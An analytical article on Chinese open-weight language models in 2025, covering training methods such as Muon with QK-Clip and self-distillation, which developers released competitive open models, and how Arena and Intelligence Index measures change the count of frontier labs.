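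Many other open-weight labs have since adopted sparse attention, which was part of DeepSeek's proposed remedy for the gap. A year later, *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) put the gap at roughly six months and observed that it had begun to widen just as open labs switched to sparse attention. Sparse attention may therefore have contributed to the widening, but the timing alone is weak evidence, and DeepSeek was already describing a widening gap when its own first sparse-attention model was barely two months old.

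### Kimi K2's trillion-parameter run

Moonshot's main concern in training Kimi K2 was that good text is running short, so it chose the Muon optimizer to help the model learn more from each token. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's training errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each number in a weight matrix separately. The newer Muon works on the matrix as a whole, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that Muon needs significantly fewer training steps.

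At each step, Muon takes a running average of recent corrections and "orthogonalizes" it. This makes the update about equally large in every direction the matrix could change, so a few dominant patterns in the data do not drown out rarer ones. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon substantially outperformed AdamW with the same model size and amount of computing.

But Muon becomes unstable at scale. Inside each attention head, the model multiplies a "query" from one token by a "key" from another to determine how much weight to give the second token when processing the first. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, these products quickly passed 1,000. Values that high usually cause sudden jumps in the model's error, called loss spikes, and can ruin a training run.

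Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, sets a ceiling of 100. After each training step, it finds any head whose largest query-key product, S, exceeds the ceiling and shrinks that head's query and key weights so that their product is multiplied by γ = 100/S. If S is 400, for example, γ is 0.25, so QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which brings S back to 100. It leaves the other heads unchanged, since only a few exceed the ceiling.

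Moonshot calls the combination MuonClip and used it to pretrain K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest products stayed at the ceiling for about the first 30 percent of training and then fell on their own.

Moonshot also had a language model rewrite its best texts in different styles. In a test on factual questions, an early version of K2 scored 23.8 percent after ten passes over the same original text and 28.9 percent after one pass over ten rewritten versions.

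For K2's post-training, Moonshot generated many examples of tool use in simulated and real software. Its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed automatic checks and answers that K2 itself graded highly against written criteria. Moonshot reports that K2, without extended reasoning, solved 65.8 percent of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and scored 49.5 percent on the 2025 AIME.

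Adoption by other developers, who have their own training runs at stake, is better evidence of the quality of this work than Moonshot's scores. Nvidia's Megatron Core, a widely used software library for training large models, supports MuonClip. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training the Korean model of the same name with Muon and QK-Clip. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 688-billion-parameter model from the South Korean government's AI program, cites Moonshot's findings as a reason for using 64 attention heads.

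K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, was one of the first open models that could make several hundred tool calls in a row. Williams credits this ability with making longer agent tasks practical. K2 Thinking also showed a drawback of open weights: performance can depend on who runs the model. Lambert and Brand report that outside hosting companies struggled to run it correctly, and that its results on one agent test differed greatly between a third-party service and Moonshot's own.

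### How Z.ai merged three specialists into GLM-4.5

GLM-4.5 was Z.ai's first MoE model. It came with a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Z.ai trained specialist models separately and then taught a single model to do what all of them could. The company calls the specialists "experts", but they are complete models, not the small sub-networks in an MoE layer that are also called experts.

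*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a two-stage training process. In the first stage, Z.ai made three specialist models, one each for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. Each learned the basics from a small set of worked examples, then improved through reinforcement learning in its own area. In the second stage, the specialists produced millions of answers. Z.ai removed repetitive or truncated ones, checked answers to objective questions for correctness, scored answers to subjective questions with reward models, and confirmed that agent tasks had ended in the right state. It then trained the base model on the remaining answers.

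This is called self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a different, usually larger model, but here the teachers were specialized versions from the same lab. This lets each specialist improve at its own kind of task without making the others worse. Z.ai also included many answers with no visible reasoning, so the finished model can answer a casual question immediately and still work through a hard one.

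When Z.ai dropped the half of its training questions with the shortest answers, the model's scores in math and science rose by 2 to 4 percent. Collecting four answers to each remaining hard question added another 1 to 2 percent.

Z.ai's GLM-4.5 is narrower than DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 but has more layers, because Z.ai found that deeper models reasoned better. It also has 96 attention heads, a large number for its width. The extra heads did not reduce training error, but they consistently raised scores on reasoning benchmarks. Moonshot, which had released Kimi K2 17 days earlier, chose fewer heads after judging its experiments mainly by training error and the computation needed for long texts.

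In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-4.5 scored 91.0 percent on the 2024 AIME and 64.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Its average score across 12 benchmarks ranked third among the models Z.ai compared. GLM-4.6 followed two months later, and Williams considered it a solid model that was particularly good at coding.

DeepSeek used a similar method for V3.2. It trained specialists in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used them to generate training data for the final model. The model trained on this data was only slightly weaker than the specialists in their own areas, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

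### One flagship or a family of sizes

Alibaba's first Qwen3 release had eight models. Six are dense, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and two are MoE models, with 30 billion and 235 billion. Moonshot, by contrast, works on one main line of models at a time, and Brand and Lambert describe Z.ai similarly.

In the Stanford brief, Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this difference to resources. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power and concentrate it on a flagship model, whereas Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has the resources to develop many. Alibaba probably also has a commercial motive, since a company that adapts a small Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it.

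Small models also take less compute to train once a large one exists. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage post-training process for the flagship, broadly similar to R1's. The reinforcement learning stage for reasoning used GRPO and only 3,995 questions with checkable answers. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent.

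For the smaller models, Alibaba replaced this process with distillation. Each small model first learned from answers written by larger ones. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to those of a larger model. Distillation worked better than putting a small model through all four stages and took a tenth of the computing time.

The other labs also had more than one model. Z.ai had GLM-4.5-Air, and DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by retraining existing models, some from Alibaba's Qwen family and others from Meta's Llama family.

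Qwen3 also let users choose between step-by-step reasoning and a direct answer within one model, and limit the amount of reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence telling it to answer with what it has. Alibaba found that the model could handle such interruptions without being trained for them. The company presented the combined design as a key innovation in April, but by July the 2507 update of the largest model came in two separate versions, one for reasoning and one for direct answers. In December, Brand and Lambert observed that open-model developers in general were going back to separate versions.

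Alibaba trained all eight models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, more than twice as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. It reports that before post-training, the largest of the eight beat DeepSeek-V3 on 14 of 15 benchmarks with about a third of the total parameters. After post-training, that model scored 81.5 percent on the 2025 AIME. But Qwen3-Max, the largest model in the series, is closed, so Alibaba can do more than Qwen's open releases show.

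Alibaba can have a disappointing flagship and still be the default choice for people who need a small model. A lab with a single model line depends on its latest release, and may lose attention if a rival publishes something better a month later. But concentrating on one model has let companies much smaller than Alibaba compete with its best models.

### MiniMax and Meituan

MiniMax changed its design more radically during 2025 than any of the other five. M1, released in June, was designed to process very long texts with less computation. It replaced ordinary attention in seven of every eight layers with "lightning attention", which condenses the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The computation in those layers therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. The summary loses detail,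 so every eighth layer kept ordinary attention. MiniMax reported that M1 could handle a million tokens of input and needed about a quarter of R1's computation to generate 100,000 tokens.

The model was efficient, but it impressed few people. Z.ai reported that GLM-4.5-Air matched or beat MiniMax's model with less than a quarter of the parameters. Z.ai was a competitor running its own tests, but Lambert and Brand also wrote that MiniMax's models before M2 had usually performed worse than the company claimed.

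For M2, in October, MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in every layer. It said that more efficient kinds had looked fine in small tests but lost accuracy on multi-step reasoning in larger models. Instead, it reduced computation by cutting active parameters from 46 billion to 10 billion, the lowest number in the table. MiniMax aimed M2 at coding and agent work and reported a score of 69.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. There is some independent evidence of the improvement. After its free trial ended, M2 remained among the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

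MiniMax abandoned its compute-saving form of attention within weeks of DeepSeek adopting a different one. DeepSeek's method keeps every earlier token available and selects among them, while the method in MiniMax's M1 compresses them. The results suggest that how a lab reduces the compute used for attention matters more than whether it does.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash varies the amount of computation from token to token, whereas most MoE models activate the same number of parameters for every token. It includes "zero-computation experts", which return their input unchanged, so the model does less work when the router sends an easy token to some of them. LongCat-Flash activates about 19 billion to 31 billion parameters per token, and an automatic control keeps the average near 27 billion.

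Meituan's second change reduces the time chips spend waiting. The experts in a large MoE model are spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel between them. Meituan rearranged the connections between layers so that the chips can do other calculations while the tokens travel. The company reported that it trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the model produces over 100 tokens per second and solved 60.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified.

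Meituan's LongCat-Flash is the eighth entry in the Stanford brief's score table, well above the original R1. Adding Meituan to the brief's thirteen names makes fourteen.

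## The other developers on the list, and those it left out

Besides DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, the Stanford list has eight developers: Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, StepFun, Baichuan, 01.AI and BAAI. None of the eight has a model in Meinhardt and colleagues' table of 25 top open models. Four questions help to show whether each belongs on the list: which language model it released openly in 2025, whether it pretrained that model itself, whether it kept a better one closed, and how close the release came to the best open models of that month.

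Chatbot Arena is the handiest source for the last question because it puts hundreds of models on one scale. Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings* (2026) copies the whole table as it stood on 11 February 2026, with each model's license. The difference between two scores predicts how often voters prefer the higher-rated model. For a difference of d points, the expected share of votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

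A model with a 50-point lead wins 57 percent of the votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent. A gap of up to 50 points counts as close here. That limit is arbitrary, and Arena votes mostly reflect how much people like a model's answers in conversation. MiniMax's M2, which became known for coding and agent work, scored only 1347 and would fail the same test.

Several of the models are missing from the Arena table but have scores on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that when this version appeared in January 2026, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 was the best open model with 42 points, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 led overall with 51. Models from mid-2025 are at a disadvantage in this comparison because GLM-4.7 is months newer and version 4.0 replaced three older tests, including the 2025 AIME, with others such as simulated office work.

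### Baidu opened one flagship and closed the next

Baidu was the first big Chinese technology company to launch a ChatGPT-style chatbot, but ByteDance and Moonshot soon had more popular ones, and developers abroad paid more attention to the open models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had been among the strongest Chinese advocates of closed models. In March 2025 the company released ERNIE 4.5 and a reasoning model, X1, both closed, and said it would open its ERNIE models from 30 June. Fortune (2025) called the decision to open them a major strategic shift after the rise of DeepSeek, whose R1 model Baidu had already built into its search engine.

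Baidu released ten ERNIE 4.5 models on schedule. The largest has 424 billion parameters, 47 billion of them active, and the smallest is a dense model with 0.3 billion. All have the Apache 2.0 license, as Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-0.3B-PT* (2025) confirms. The larger models handle images as well as text. Some of their experts process both, while others process only one. This design is meant to keep training on images from weakening the model's performance on text.

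Baidu almost certainly pretrained these models. It used its own software framework, PaddlePaddle, and according to TechNode (2025) reported using up to 47 percent of its chips' theoretical computing speed. Baidu also had a commercial reason to open the weights. Hugging Face points out that open models can draw developers to PaddlePaddle and to the AI chips Baidu makes through its subsidiary Kunlunxin.

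Baidu's results were respectable but behind the best open models. Baidu reported that the base version of its 300-billion-parameter text model beat the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on 22 of 28 benchmarks. But V3 was six months old by then, and The Decoder noted that Baidu had published no comparison with DeepSeek's R1 and had left its own reasoning model, X1, out of the release. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) ranked the May update of R1 ahead of every other Chinese model that quarter.

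Dataconomy's *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis' results, gives ERNIE 4.5 an Intelligence Index score of 15. The model scored 41.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam. Kimi K2, which also answers without extended reasoning and came out 11 days later, did moderately better, scoring 49.5 percent in Moonshot's own tests. ERNIE 4.5 did worst on long documents (2.3 percent) and difficult tasks in a computer terminal (6.1 percent).

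In November 2025 Baidu announced ERNIE 5.0, which customers could use only through its chatbot and cloud service, at nearly eight times the price of ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, according to VentureBeat (2025). Baidu was still publishing weights, but only for models well below its best. Two days before announcing ERNIE 5.0, it had openly released a 28-billion-parameter vision model from the ERNIE 4.5 family, and it had also opened a small reasoning model with 21 billion parameters.

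Other labs cannot run ERNIE 5.0, but they can learn a good deal about how it works from what Baidu has published. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter MoE model that Baidu trained from scratch on text, images, video and audio together, and analyzes how the model's router assigns experts.

Going by Arena votes, Baidu had one of the best models in China. The January version of ERNIE 5.0 scored 1452 in February 2026, the highest of any Chinese model, though its lead over Kimi K2.5 was within the margin of error. Meinhardt and colleagues also name Baidu among the four Chinese labs that shared first place on the overall Arena table in December 2025. Baidu's model there must have been a preview of ERNIE 5.0, since no open Baidu model made their list of 25. ERNIE 5.0 did worse on the Intelligence Index, where Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* gives the preview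 29 points, 13 fewer than GLM-4.7.

### Tencent and ByteDance kept their best models closed

Tencent's main open language model of 2025 was Hunyuan-A13B, released in June. Tencent pretrained the model, an MoE with 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Its license, one of the strict ones that Interconnects remarked on, gives users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea no permission to run it. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users need separate permission. The license also bars everyone from using the model's output to improve a competing AI model, which rules out distillation, a practice many other Chinese labs allow.

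The Arena table has nine Tencent models, all closed. The best pure language model among them, a version of Hunyuan-T1 from July 2025, scored 1387, about 30 points below the May update of DeepSeek-R1. Tencent therefore had a fairly competitive language model that summer but did not publish its weights. The open Hunyuan-A13B is not in the table, so voters' opinion of it is unknown. A count of all kinds of AI models would still have to include Tencent for its open video and 3D models.

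ByteDance released Seed-OSS-36B on 20 August 2025. The dense model has 36 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 license, and it accepts 512,000 tokens of input, or 768 pages according to Artificial Analysis' *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct*. ByteDance pretrained the model and published three versions, including one pretrained without synthetic instructions, intended for researchers who want a cleaner starting point. ByteDance said the model matched or beat similar models from competitors, Jiang reports in *ByteDance unleashes open-source model to challenge AI systems from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud*.

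Seed-OSS is good for its size. Dataconomy (2026) reports an Intelligence Index score of 25, against a median of 15 for open models of similar size, and 84.7 percent on the 2025 AIME. The AIME score is slightly higher than the one Alibaba reported in April for the largest Qwen3, which has over six times as many parameters. But the best open models had improved by August. Willison (2025) quotes a comparison from an older version of the index in which Alibaba's July update of that model was already five points ahead of R1's May update. Seed-OSS also did poorly on the terminal tasks, scoring 6.8 percent.

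Brand and Lambert call Seed-OSS the "first capable LLM" that ByteDance has released openly. The Doubao app runs on other models, which ByteDance keeps closed. Hugging Face describes the company as an "AI application factory" that opens selected components and competes mainly through its products. ByteDance has also openly released a model that operates screens, a coding model and SuperGPQA, a set of questions for testing models.

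### StepFun and Huawei

StepFun started with closed models and turned to open releases after R1. Its 2025 flagship was Step3, an MoE model for text and images with 321 billion parameters, 38 billion of them active. StepFun pretrained it and released it at the end of July under Apache 2.0.

Of the eight companies, StepFun is the clearest example of a lab whose best model was open. Step3 scored 1346 on Arena, slightly above the two closed StepFun models in the table (1334 and 1321). But Step3 came out in the busiest month of the year for Chinese open models. Alibaba's July update of Qwen3 scored 1422, R1's May update 1418 and the first Kimi K2 1417. The 76-point gap means voters would choose Qwen3 over Step3 about 61 percent of the time. Step3 was clearly behind the leaders but level with MiniMax's M2, which came out three months later.

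Huawei released two Pangu models on 30 June 2025, the same day Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. The larger, Pangu Pro MoE, has 72 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active. Later in the year Huawei published the weights of Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters. Its license excludes the European Union, as Tencent's does.

Huawei trained the Pangu models on its own Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's. In Interconnects' view, the releases are mostly meant to show what those chips can do. If so, the releases would be valuable under US export controls even if the models were mediocre. Huawei says it pretrained the models itself, though critics have accused it of reusing Qwen. Huawei is the hardest of the eight to judge because no Pangu model is in the Arena table, so there is no comparable measure of how far the 718-billion-parameter version was from the best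 open models.

### Three names that no longer fit

01.AI had stopped trying to compete at the top by January 2025, when its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company would give up training very large models. That month it also set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud division. By March it was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. Its best open model in the Arena table, Yi-1.5-34B, dates from 2024 and scored 1214, more than 200 points below the July update of Qwen3. Yi-Lightning, also from 2024, scored 1329 but was never open.

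Baichuan had turned to medicine. In January 2025 it released Baichuan-M1, a small medical model with 14 billion parameters that it had pretrained from scratch. For Baichuan-M2, released in August, it instead adapted a competitor's model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Baichuan reported that M2 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. That result may be useful for hospitals, but it does not make Baichuan a developer of large general models.

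Both companies therefore probably owe their place on the Stanford list to the "AI tigers" label, not to their recent open models.

BAAI, the Beijing research institute, was an active part of the Chinese ecosystem in 2025, but more as a source of infrastructure than of frontier models. Its best-known open models, the BGE series, are embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search engine can find them. Embedding models are widely used, often alongside a chatbot, but they do not answer questions, so neither Arena nor the Intelligence Index can rate them. According to Hugging Face, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were putting more effort into tools, data and evaluation than into single models. BAAI also supports OpenBMB, a community from Tsinghua University that makes small models for phones and laptops.

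### Four developers the list left out

The Stanford list also omits several companies that were more active than these three, including Meituan and Ant Group. Ant, a payments company, worked on a larger scale than most of the listed firms. It publishes its models under the name inclusionAI, with Ling for models that answer directly and Ring for those that reason first. It released Ling-1T on 8 October 2025 and Ring-1T on 13 October. According to Artificial Analysis' *Ring-1T*, the reasoning model has a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and an MIT license. Ant pretrained the models and did not keep a stronger model closed.

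Ring-1T's scores vary widely by task. LLMBase's *inclusionai Models*, which also relays Artificial Analysis' results, lists Ring-1T at 89.3 percent on the 2025 AIME but 26.3 percent on a test of customer service with software tools, where Seed-OSS got 49.4. Its overall index score of 22.8 is lower than Seed-OSS's, although Ring-1T has about 28 times as many parameters and came out two months later. So the gap between Ring-1T and GLM-4.7 cannot be due only to Ring-1T's age. On Arena, Ant's medium-sized Ling-flash-2.0 scored 1347, about 75 points behind the best open models of September. The table does not include Ant's trillion-parameter models.

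Xiaomi came much closer. It began in April 2025 with MiMo-7B, a small reasoning model it had pretrained itself, then released small models for images and audio. In August, Interconnects could not tell whether Xiaomi meant to compete for the frontier or was only publishing research. In mid-December, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, an MoE model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, under the MIT license. Even with its reasoning mode off, the model scored 1394 on Arena. Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open model in the table when MiMo-V2-Flash appeared, scored 1429, and GLM-4.7, released a few days later, scored 1441. That put Xiaomi 35 to 47 points behind, within the 50-point limit. It was also slightly ahead of MiniMax's December model, M2.1, which scored 1387.

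MiMo-V2-Flash came too late for the Stanford brief, whose rankings stop at 4 December.

RedNote pretrained a larger model than Xiaomi's early ones but aimed lower than the leaders. Its dots.llm1, released in June 2025 under an MIT license, has 142 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active. RedNote said the model performed about as well as Qwen2.5-72B, which was nine months old by then. That Qwen model scored 1303 on Arena, 115 points below the May update of R1. RedNote's model for reading text in scanned documents impressed people more, and Interconnects writes that its quality surprised many.

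The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, develops the InternLM language models. It pretrained InternLM3, an 8-billion-parameter model, itself and released it in January 2025. It built Intern-S1, a much larger scientific model released that July, by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further on several trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. That goes far beyond ordinary fine-tuning, but Alibaba did the original pretraining. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a system for testing other developers' models.

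### How many pass

The table shows the answers for all twelve developers. A "yes" in the last column means the developer had a model within 50 Arena points of the best open model of the month. The Intelligence Index scores are from version 4.0, on which GLM-4.7 scores 42.

| Developer | Main open language model of 2025 | Pretrained it? | Best model open? | Close to the open frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
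| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B | Yes | No | Open model not rated on Arena |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | Yes | No | No (index score 15) |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B | Yes | No | No (index score 25) |
| Huawei | Pangu Pro MoE, Pangu Ultra MoE | Disputed | Yes | Not rated on Arena |
| StepFun | Step3 | Yes | Yes | No (76 points behind) |
| Baichuan | Baichuan-M2, for medicine | No, built on Qwen2.5 | Unclear | Not rated on Arena |
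| 01.AI | None of note | No | No | No (2024 model, over 200 points behind) |
| BAAI | None; BGE models for search | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ant Group | Ling-1T, Ring-1T | Yes | Yes | No (index score 23) |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes (35 to 47 points behind) |
| RedNote | dots.llm1 | Yes | Yes | No (about 115 points behind) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern-S1 | No, built on Qwen3 | Yes | Not rated on Arena |

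None of the eight listed developers clearly passes all four tests. Of the four that the list left out, only Xiaomi clearly passes them all, with a model released in the last weeks of the year. StepFun and Ant fail only the score test. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all had better models than their open ones but kept them closed.

The third-quarter edition of Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) put more than a dozen labs, "mostly from China", only months behind the four American leaders. The year-end edition named just four Chinese labs at the frontier: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Both descriptions fit the table, and they are compatible because the first allows for a lag of some months.

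The word "powerful" in the Stanford sentence sets a looser standard than the four tests. One reasonable reading is that a developer must have pretrained a general-purpose language model of at least 30 billion parameters and openly released it in 2025. If Huawei's account of Pangu is true, ten of the thirteen listed developers meet that standard, all except Baichuan, 01.AI and BAAI. Four unlisted developers, Meituan, Ant, RedNote and Xiaomi, also meet it. That makes fourteen by the end of the year, or thirteen on 4 December, before Xiaomi released its large model.

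So the count of more than a dozen holds narrowly, although three of the thirteen names don't belong in it. Leaving out Huawei, or treating Ant as part of Alibaba, reduces the December figure to exactly twelve, and doing both reduces it to eleven.

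## How the number changes with the measure

One table in the Stanford brief gives two quite different counts of competitive Chinese labs. Meinhardt and colleagues rank the 25 open models with the highest Chatbot Arena scores on 4 December 2025 and also list each model's Intelligence Index score. If a competitive model is one that scores higher than the table's only American entry, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then five Chinese labs qualify on Arena, with 22 releases, but only two qualify on the index, with three releases.

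| Lab | Releases above gpt-oss-120b on Arena | Best Arena score | Best index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 8 | 1427 | 62 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 1426 | 58 |
| Moonshot AI | 3 | 1438 | 66 |
| Z.ai | 3 | 1442 | 56 |
| Meituan | 1 | 1420 | 49 |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b) | – | 1368 | 59 |

### Five labs or two

The total of 22 is a little high. One of Alibaba's eight entries, Qwen-VL-Max, is probably not open. Alibaba tends to use the name "Max" for models it keeps closed. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, and an earlier Epoch AI table lists Qwen2.5-Max the same way. DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2-Exp each appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, although each is a single download. Without Qwen-VL-Max and the two duplicates, 19 separate open models remain. The number of labs stays at five because Alibaba and DeepSeek both have other entries.

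The index count is much lower mainly because reasoning raises a model's index score but barely changes its Arena rating. The table shows this difference for four models, which have separate entries for direct answers and for reasoning.

| Model | Arena, direct | Arena, reasoning | Index, direct | Index, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 1418 | 1416 | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1427 | 1411 | 49 | 62 |
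| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1418 | 1417 | 47 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1418 | 1421 | 47 | 58 |

Reasoning adds 11 to 13 points on the index, which consists largely of exam questions, programming problems and tasks with software tools. On Arena, it barely changes scores or slightly lowers them. Many Arena questions are probably easy enough that a good direct answer satisfies the voter.

This matters for the count because gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model. Meituan's only entry, LongCat-Flash-Chat, answers directly. It scored 49, which equals the direct-answer scores of the two Alibaba models above and is slightly better than DeepSeek's, although another Alibaba model that answers directly, Qwen3-Next, scored 57. Meituan's low place on the index is therefore weaker evidence about its training than it seems. The gap between Arena and the index is even wider for the French company Mistral, whose Mistral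 Large 3 is fourth on Arena with 1429 but has the lowest index score in the table, 40.

### Two models missing from the table

MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are not in the brief's table. M2's Arena score was too low for the top 25, and V3.2 came out only three days before the cut-off. Both did well on the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), M2 set a record for open models on 27 October that lasted until Kimi K2 Thinking appeared in early November. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.

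If M2's 61 and V3.2's 66 go into the brief's column, four Chinese labs beat gpt-oss-120b instead of two. But this mixes figures from two places, and they don't agree. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) gives the scores as its publisher measured them on 7 November:

| Model | Index score in the Stanford brief | Artificial Analysis, 7 November |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66 | 67 |
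| gpt-oss-120b | 59 | 61 |
| MiniMax-M2 | – | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 62 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 58 | 57 |

The Stanford figures came through OpenLM, a site that republishes Arena rankings, and may date from a different day or refer to different settings. The five-point difference for Qwen3 is enough to change whether Alibaba clears the bar. On Artificial Analysis's own numbers, Moonshot was the only Chinese lab clearly ahead of gpt-oss-120b in early November, and MiniMax was level with that model. DeepSeek also moved clearly ahead of it on 1 December with V3.2.

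The table below shows the count for each measure. It also includes MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the Stanford brief lists, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 39 benchmarks into one scale.

| Test, early December 2025 | Chinese labs that pass | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Arena score above gpt-oss-120b | 5 | Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meituan |
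| MMLU-Pro score above gpt-oss-120b | 5 | The same five |
| ECI score above gpt-oss-120b | At least 4 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai |
| Intelligence Index, brief's column plus M2 and V3.2 | 4 | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax |
| Intelligence Index, brief's column alone | 2 | Moonshot, Alibaba |
| Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's own scores | 2 | Moonshot, DeepSeek (MiniMax level) |
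| Open model in first place on Arena, ties included | 2 | Z.ai, Moonshot |

Together, the tests yield six labs. The same six had the strongest 2025 releases on other grounds, which is some evidence that the list doesn't depend on one leaderboard. But gpt-oss-120b was not an especially high standard, since it was four months old and well behind OpenAI's closed models.

The developers' ranking also changes with the version of the index. Version 4.0 introduced new tests in January 2026. On that version, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 level at 42, with MiniMax's M2.1 two points lower. Z.ai had trailed DeepSeek on the old version. Part of its gain comes from GLM-4.7, which was released after the brief, so the new tests don't explain all of it.

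### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena chooses the ratings that best predict the recorded votes, using a formula that converts the difference between two models' ratings into an expected share of votes. Only the differences matter. With a 74-point lead over OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 is expected to win about 60 percent of their contests.

Every rating has a margin of error. If two equally good models meet 2,000 times, there is a 95 percent chance that the result will be within about 2.2 percentage points of an even split, equivalent to about 15 rating points. The best models from the five Chinese labs are within 22 points of each other, so the leader, Z.ai, would be expected to beat fifth-placed Meituan in only 53 percent of votes. The evidence that all five are ahead of gpt-oss-120b is therefore much stronger than the evidence for their order.

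Arena's own site accounts for this by allowing ties. It gives each rating a range of uncertainty, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. So two models with overlapping ranges can share a rank even if their scores differ.

The ranks in the Stanford table are much coarser, so a shared rank means only that two models' scores fall in the same broad band. Third place, for example, covers scores from 1411 down to 1358. With a gap of 53 points, voters would prefer the higher-scoring model 58 percent of the time.

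Meinhardt and colleagues put Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu in first place on the full Arena table, tied with the leading American labs, but only Z.ai and Moonshot got there with a model that anyone could download. Baidu's model was closed. Alibaba's must have been closed too, since its best open model is in second place, and was presumably Qwen3-Max.

Scores from different dates or different copies of the table are also hard to compare. In May 2025, Arena began correcting its default scores for style, because voters tend to favor longer or more elaborately formatted answers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) adds 59.2 points to older scores to put them on the new scale. A model's score can also differ a lot between copies without any known change of method. The July version of Kimi K2 has 1380 points in the Stanford table but 1417 in the copy from February 2026, a bigger gap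 than the one between the five labs.

### How developers can raise a score

The Stanford brief warns that developers can game Arena. They can test several unpublished versions of a model and release only the one that scores best. Suppose a lab enters ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 15 points. The best of the ten will on average score about 12 points too high by luck. That is more than half the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked Chinese labs. A developer can also train a model to write in the style voters like, which raises its chance of winning but not its ability to solve problems.

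Public benchmarks have a different weakness because their questions circulate on the internet and can end up in the training data, with or without the developer's knowledge. Developers can also train on similar questions, which raises the score but improves other skills much less.

Independent testing removes some of these problems. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and again in 2026. But independent testers also disagree at times. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, CAISI measured 46 percent for DeepSeek's V4 and 79 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the test's organizers measured 85 percent for GPT-5.5. The prompts, the software around the model and the amount of reasoning allowed can affect the result. A difference of a few points between testers is normal, and several of the counts above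 depend on differences that small.

Good benchmark scores may not carry over to ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, judged that DeepSeek's V3.2 model was good for its price, strongest in mathematics, and worse in practice than on benchmarks. Mowshowitz had asked readers for their experiences and received almost no replies, which seemed a bad sign for a supposedly frontier model. This is informal evidence from one commentator's readers, who mostly speak English and have easy access to American alternatives. V3.2 also scored well on several independent benchmarks, so DeepSeek had not simply made up its numbers.

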